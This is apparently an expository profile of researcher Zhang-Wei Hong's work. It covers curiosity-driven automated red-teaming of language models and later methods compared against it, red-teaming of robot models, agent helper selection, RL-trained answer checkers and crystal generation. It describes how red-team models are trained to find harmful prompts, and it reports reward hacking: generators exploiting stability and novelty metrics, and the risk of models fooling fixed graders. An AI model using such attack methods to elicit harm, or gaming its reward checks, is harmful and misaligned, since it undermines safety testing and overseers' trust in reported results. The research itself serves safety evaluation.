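Hong and colleagues acknowledged that the novelty weights need manual tuning and that the best values may depend on the model and the task. They used the same weights throughout. They suggested EIPO, Hong's 2022 algorithm for adjusting the weight of curiosity during training, as a possible remedy but did not test it.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*, found that CRT's fixed weights were a problem. Its success rate dropped sharply against safety-trained Llama models. Their method requires only that replies pass a toxicity threshold, so above it the red-team model can concentrate on variety. When replies fall short, the method raises the weight on toxicity, an adjustment that resembles EIPO's.

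They also found a flaw in the reward for novelty in meaning. It averages a prompt's similarity to all earlier prompts, so after 10,000 prompts one more hardly changes the average. A red-team model that finds an unusual topic can stay there for a long time with little loss of reward. Zhao and colleagues instead compared each prompt only with its nearest neighbours among the earlier ones. With ten neighbours, ten near-copies are enough to remove the reward.

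Better weights may not be enough to make training stable. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes experiments with a different diversity term. In one setup, the term made attacks more varied and more successful on unfamiliar tasks, but slightly worse on familiar ones. In the setup that had worked best without the term, adding it made training collapse.

### Newer methods compared with CRT

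Several later teams used CRT as a baseline for their own methods. Beutel and colleagues had a language model generate many different attack goals, then trained a red-team model to pursue them and to vary its style from one attempt to the next.

Others used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than to maximize reward as RL usually does. If only two prompts existed, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, a GFlowNet would produce the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, whereas ordinary RL would converge on the first. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) made this training more stable by comparing prompts in pairs and filtering out gibberish.

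*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) combined a GFlowNet with a changing target. The researchers periodically trained the target to refuse the prompts already found, which removed the reward for them, and restarted the red-team model from scratch. Hong's 2019 robot work also had a changing target, whereas CRT keeps its target fixed.

| Comparison | Measure | Plain RL | CRT | Newer method |
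|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beutel and colleagues | Success rate | 96% | 69% | 86% |
| Beutel and colleagues | Average diversity of prompts | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Yun and colleagues | Attacks blocked after safety training on the prompts | 81% | 83% | 99.7% |
| Kwon and colleagues | Success rate | 92% | 37% | 93% |
| Kwon and colleagues | Distinct attacks among 1,024 prompts | 3 | 4 | 134 |

CRT did only a little better than plain RL on most of the measures of variety and usefulness, and its success rate was lower. Its results also varied widely between runs in the OpenAI tests. Beutel and colleagues wrote that CRT's prompts looked "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite their diversity scores. Hong states in the thesis abstract that rewarding diversity also makes the prompts more successful, which was true in the original tests with instructions but not in these later comparisons with plain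 RL.

Some of the gap may come from how the teams measured. Hong and colleagues counted every prompt the model wrote during training, while Kwon and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from the finished model. A model that keeps switching to new kinds of prompts can write a narrow range at the end of training and still have written a wide range overall. Each team was also promoting its own method.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared the methods more evenly in *RedRFT*. They implemented CRT and four other methods in the same codebase and scored the whole training record. Zhao and colleagues' method still beat CRT, but no method scored above 0.5 on their combined measure of toxicity and diversity. They tested only GPT-2, so the ranking might change with larger models. In late 2026, researchers were still studying why red-team models lose variety during training, for example in *Attacker Diversity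 Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026).

### Public statements and the risk of misuse

Hong told MIT CSAIL that every large language model had to go through a very long period of red-teaming, and that this was "not going to be sustainable" if developers wanted to update models in rapidly changing environments. Hong presented CRT as a faster and more effective form of quality assurance. Agrawal similarly argued that people could not check thousands of frequently updated models by hand. The team also hoped to use a language model as the classifier, so that a company could test a chatbot against its own policy document.

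The later work strengthens the case for automation, which does not depend on CRT being the best method. Automation does need a reliable classifier, because without one people would have to check tens of thousands of replies by hand, which is the kind of work it was meant to save.

A tool that finds harmful prompts can also help people who want to use them, and the researchers published their code. In the paper's short ethics statement, they acknowledged that their methods could be misused, but said that their goal was to improve safety and that simulated attacks help developers build defences. They did not discuss whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

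### Red-teaming robots

Later in 2024, Hong returned to robots with *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, a NeurIPS workshop paper on finding ordinary instructions that robots fail to follow (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024). Sathwik Karnik and Hong led the project together. Karnik built the first version, and Hong improved it, scaled up the experiments and wrote most of the paper. Nishant Abhangi, the third joint first author, had started exploring the topic. Two co-authors came from Amazon.

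The researchers gave the AI model GPT-4o a picture of a robot's surroundings and a brief description of a task, such as opening a drawer. GPT-4o wrote five sets of instructions for the task, and the program kept the most varied set. A simulated robot then tried to carry them out, and the ones it failed at went back to GPT-4o as examples for the next round. The method uses no RL, so choosing among several sets takes the place of the novelty rewards in CRT.

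On the CALVIN benchmark, a robot model succeeded on 90% of attempts with the original instructions and 53% with the new ones. On another benchmark, RLBench, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. Karnik and colleagues suspected that the formulaic instructions in RLBench had left the model unprepared for normal speech. Even OpenVLA, a large model with seven billion parameters, picked up a drink can 76% of the time with the standard instruction but only about 31% with the new ones.

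Many of the failures involved simple wording. The robot never opened the drawer when told to grip the handle gently and "pull it towards yourself". Unusual synonyms and instructions with several steps also caused failures. When one robot model failed on an instruction, a second model often failed on it too.

The researchers also showed robots knocking objects off a table. Some instructions asked for this, but others were harmless, such as an order to turn a block slightly while keeping it in place. A filter for dangerous instructions would not catch the harmless ones. The researchers gave only examples and did not measure how often this happened.

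All the tests took place in simulation and involved only handling objects. The researchers relied on GPT-4o to write instructions that the robot could reasonably carry out, so some failures may reflect unclear instructions. However, a program checked the outcome in the simulator, such as whether the drawer was open, which is a more reliable test of failure than a classifier's rating of a sentence. Later work on robot safety, including *RedVLA* (2026), cites the paper.

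## Work at the MIT-IBM lab since 2025

Hong has worked at the MIT-IBM lab since January 2025, according to Hong's CV, after an internship there in 2023. Hong's job title is "research scientist" on the CV and "Principal Investigator and Research Staff Member" on Hong's personal page. The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's profile *Zhang-Wei Hong* describes Hong as a staff research member with IBM Research, so IBM is probably the employer. The lab's page *Who we are* still listed Hong in August 2026.

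The lab opened on MIT's campus in 2017 as the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. IBM committed the money and put its researchers there to work with MIT professors and students. David Cox of IBM and Aude Oliva of MIT co-direct it. In IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, Cox said that a company cannot just "throw money over the wall" to a university, and that a ten-year commitment had given people time to develop relationships. Other companies take part as corporate members, and some of the research goes into Granite, IBM's family of open-source models, according to the lab's *MIT IBM Watson AI Lab 2023 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

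On April 29, 2026, MIT and IBM renamed the lab the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab and added quantum computing to its scope (MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, 2026, *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches*). AI is now one of three areas with their own leads, alongside algorithms and quantum computing.

### Why use reinforcement learning for discovery?

Hong's stated subject is computational discovery, such as finding a new material or a robot controller by testing candidates on a system whose workings are unknown. According to the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab profile, Hong believes reinforcement learning suits these problems because it learns through interaction, much as people discover things by trial and error. A model that only imitates examples is at a disadvantage when nobody has found a good example yet.

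Hong names two obstacles, scarce feedback and a lack of diverse solutions, both of which also appear in the doctoral thesis. Diversity matters to a chemist, for example, because some promising compounds will turn out to be useless for reasons the reward did not cover.

The argument also depends on trials that take few enough resources to repeat and a score that measures what people want. Both are hard to get. Trials used the most resources in Hong's work on software agents, and the score is the weak point in the work on materials.

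### Choosing helpers for a software agent

A software agent is a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code. In a typical task, it receives a real bug report from GitHub and earns a reward of 1 if its patch passes every test, and 0 otherwise. The reward is sparse and comes only at the end of a long, compute-intensive attempt.

In *BOAD*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) suspected that agents do badly on unfamiliar bugs partly because a single model keeps everything it has read until the job is done. An agent that is editing a line no longer needs the details of how it found the file. They therefore split the job between an orchestrator, which plans the work, and helpers, which each do one part and report back. The orchestrator and helpers all run on the same language model with different instructions, so designing a helper mostly means writing a prompt.

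It is hard to find helpers that work well together. Twenty candidates make 1,140 possible teams of three, and each team needs many slow attempts before its results are reliable. Xu and colleagues treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler has a limited number of plays on several machines with unknown average payouts. Staying with the best machine so far risks missing a better one, but playing all of them equally wastes money on the bad ones. In BOAD, each helper is a machine, and its payout is a score between 0 and 1 for how much it helped.

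The search works as follows:

1. Anthropic's Claude 4 writes an initial set of helpers. A warm-up stage then rewrites their descriptions until the orchestrator can call them correctly.
2. At the start of each round, the program may add a new helper unlike the existing ones. The probability is $\theta/(\theta + N)$, where $N$ is the number of helpers so far and $\theta$ is a constant, so additions become rarer.
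3. The program picks the three helpers with the highest value of the formula below and writes instructions for an orchestrator to lead them.
4. The team tries to fix 12 bugs, each from a different software project.
5. Claude reads the record of each attempt and judges whether each helper was useful. The share of favorable verdicts is the helper's score for the round.

The formula, called the upper confidence bound, is

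$$\text{UCB} = \hat{\mu} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the helper's average score so far, $t$ is the round number and $n$ is how many times the program has picked the helper. In round 10, a helper with an average of 0.7 after eight trials gets 0.7 + 0.76 = 1.46. One with an average of 0.5 after two trials gets 0.5 + 1.52 = 2.02, so the program picks it first. Like the curiosity rewards in Hong's earlier work, the second term favors whatever the search has tried least. Xu and colleagues ran only 20 rounds, so this term stayed large and the search kept spreading its trials widely.

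With the two helpers that Claude judged most helpful, the system fixed 20.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Live, a set of 300 recent ones. It fixed 15.3% when Xu and colleagues instead chose two helpers by a simpler score, the share of bugs that each helper's teams fixed. A useless helper can score well this way if its teammates are good, and a useful one gets no credit when a teammate ruins the patch.

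They also tested the final system on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 bugs that includes the 12 used in the search. Every row in this table uses the same model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct.

| System | Verified | Live |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 49.8% | 12.3% |
| With helpers designed by people | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| With helpers found by evolutionary search | 46.0% | 17.0% |
| With helpers found by BOAD | 53.2% | 20.0% |

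BOAD ranked second on the Live leaderboard at the time, ahead of systems that used much larger models. It also used about 24% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on Live than the single agent, despite the extra communication. The gain on Verified is small, which fits the idea that helpers matter most on unfamiliar bugs.

Better instructions alone explain perhaps half the gain on Live. When the researchers had Claude improve the single agent's prompt without adding helpers, the agent's score rose from 12.3% to 16.3%. The number of helpers is a bigger concern. The researchers tried teams of one to five on Live itself, and only the team of two reached 20%. The others scored between 13.7% and 16.7%, and the team of five fixed only four more bugs than the single agent. If the researchers chose two after seeing these scores, the 20% somewhat overstates how well the method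 works.

They read attempts in which the two systems had different outcomes. The single agent often made sprawling edits that broke something else, while the team wrote shorter patches. When the team did worse, it was usually because a helper made a mistake, such as misreading the bug report, and the orchestrator accepted it without checking. The two helpers also improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a different model, but only from 13.7% to 16.3%.

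Iris Xu, a former intern at the lab and an MIT undergraduate whom Hong mentors, led the project, designed the core algorithm and ran all the experiments. Hong, the last author, led the writing and the development of the idea, and coordinated the team. Aldo Pareja, who had worked on CRT, was also a co-author. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2026.

### Training models to check their reasoning

Two papers from 2025 apply RL to reasoning. A common way to get better answers from a language model is to sample many and have a second model pick the best. In *Satori*, Shen, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single model to search within one answer. The model can write special markers that prompt it to continue, reflect on its work or explore another solution, according to the TWIML AI Podcast's *Teaching LLMs to Self-Reflect with Reinforcement Learning with Maohao Shen* (2025). It first learned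 the format from a small set of examples, then practised with RL on a much larger scale. The seven-billion-parameter model achieved state-of-the-art results on mathematics benchmarks and also did well on other kinds of tasks. Hong's co-authors included Cox, the lab's IBM director.

In *RL Tango* (2025), Kaiwen Zha, Hong and colleagues kept the second model and trained it too. A model that learns from a fixed checker may find answers that fool it, the same risk that CRT runs with its toxicity classifier. In RL Tango, the checker marks each step of a solution right or wrong, then gives a verdict on the whole. It is rewarded mainly for a correct final verdict, so nobody has to label the individual steps. Early in training, almost every solution was wrong, so the checker learned to reject everything. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to the rare correct solutions.

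Compared with ordinary RL, the method raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 37.0% to 46.1%. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult school competition, the score rose from 10% to 20%, but that is only three more correct answers out of 30. Although they trained the checker, the researchers still reduced its influence as training went on, to lower the risk that the other model would learn to exploit it.

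### Materials, catalysts and glucose

The materials paper is the most direct test of Hong's view of discovery. A crystal repeats one small block of atoms, so a short text can describe it by giving the block's shape, the elements and their positions. Language models can therefore propose crystals by writing such texts, but those trained only on known materials tend to reproduce familiar patterns.

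In a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, *Generating Stable Materials with Large Language Model Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Nofit Segal and colleagues trained a language model to propose crystals, with rewards based on the crystals' calculated energy. Lower energy generally means a more stable material, and a program can calculate it for a crystal that nobody has made. The trained model's crystals had higher predicted stability than those from the original model or from one trained on examples, and more of them were previously unreported. Hong's page lists what seems to be the same work under the title *Towards Generating Stable Materials via Large Language Models with Reinforcement Learning Finetuning*.

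Researchers often measure a crystal's stability by its energy above the hull. The hull is the lowest energy that known materials, alone or mixed, can reach with the same elements in the same proportions. If a proposed crystal has an energy of −1.0 electronvolts per atom and the known materials reach −1.2, the crystal lies 0.2 above the hull and would tend to break up into those materials.

Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, used this measure to train a generator that does not write text. The share of its crystals that were new, distinct and no more than 0.1 above the hull rose from 13.4% to 45.5%. Picking the best of many samples from the untrained generator gave 7.7%, partly because so many of those picked were known materials. This supports Hong's argument, since reinforcement learning found crystals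 that sampling and sorting did not.

This result took several attempts because the generator kept exploiting the reward. One version learned to pack a single element, such as magnesium, into new arrangements. These counted as new materials because they have energies close to the hull and match no known structure. They made up more than half of the apparent successes. Another version drifted towards combinations of elements with few known competitors, where the energy estimates were misleading. Prakash and colleagues added rules against both.

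The repacked magnesium also satisfied the measures of predicted stability and novelty, so improvements on them are weak evidence of useful materials unless someone examines the crystals. This does not show that Hong and Segal's model exploited these measures.

Diversity is also a practical problem in materials design. Prakash and colleagues note that crystal generators trained with RL often end up producing only a few compositions, and other teams have countered this with rewards for variety. *PLaID++*, another team's paper on language models for designing materials, also reports that applying RL naively does not work when the goal is many candidates instead of one correct answer.

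Hong had a smaller part in two large collaborations published in 2025. Hong was fifth of 24 authors on a *Nature* paper presenting a robotic platform for discovering catalysts made of several elements, and second of 32 on an *npj Digital Medicine* paper developing an RL model for controlling patients' glucose after heart surgery. The model uses distributional RL, which estimates the whole range of an action's possible outcomes instead of only the average. This can matter in medicine because two doses with the same average result may carry very different risks of a dangerous one. Agrawal is an author of both papers, so Hong's work on them may date back to the PhD.

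### How much of the work concerns safety?

ML Anthology lists seven of Hong's papers from 2025 and ICLR 2026, on topics including reasoning, robot simulation and reward design. Hong's page and CV add five more from 2025, including three on materials, catalysts and glucose. Judging by their titles, none of the twelve appears to be mainly about safety. Both of Hong's red-teaming papers date from 2024.

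Some of this work overlaps with AI safety. RL Tango deals with models that exploit their graders, which is also a safety problem. Xu and colleagues ran their software agents in isolated containers because an agent might delete a user's files, and they warned that people could misuse such agents to write harmful code. Hong's page still lists AI safety, alongside drug discovery, as a use for methods that find many different solutions, though the only paper it cites for these methods is the CRT paper.
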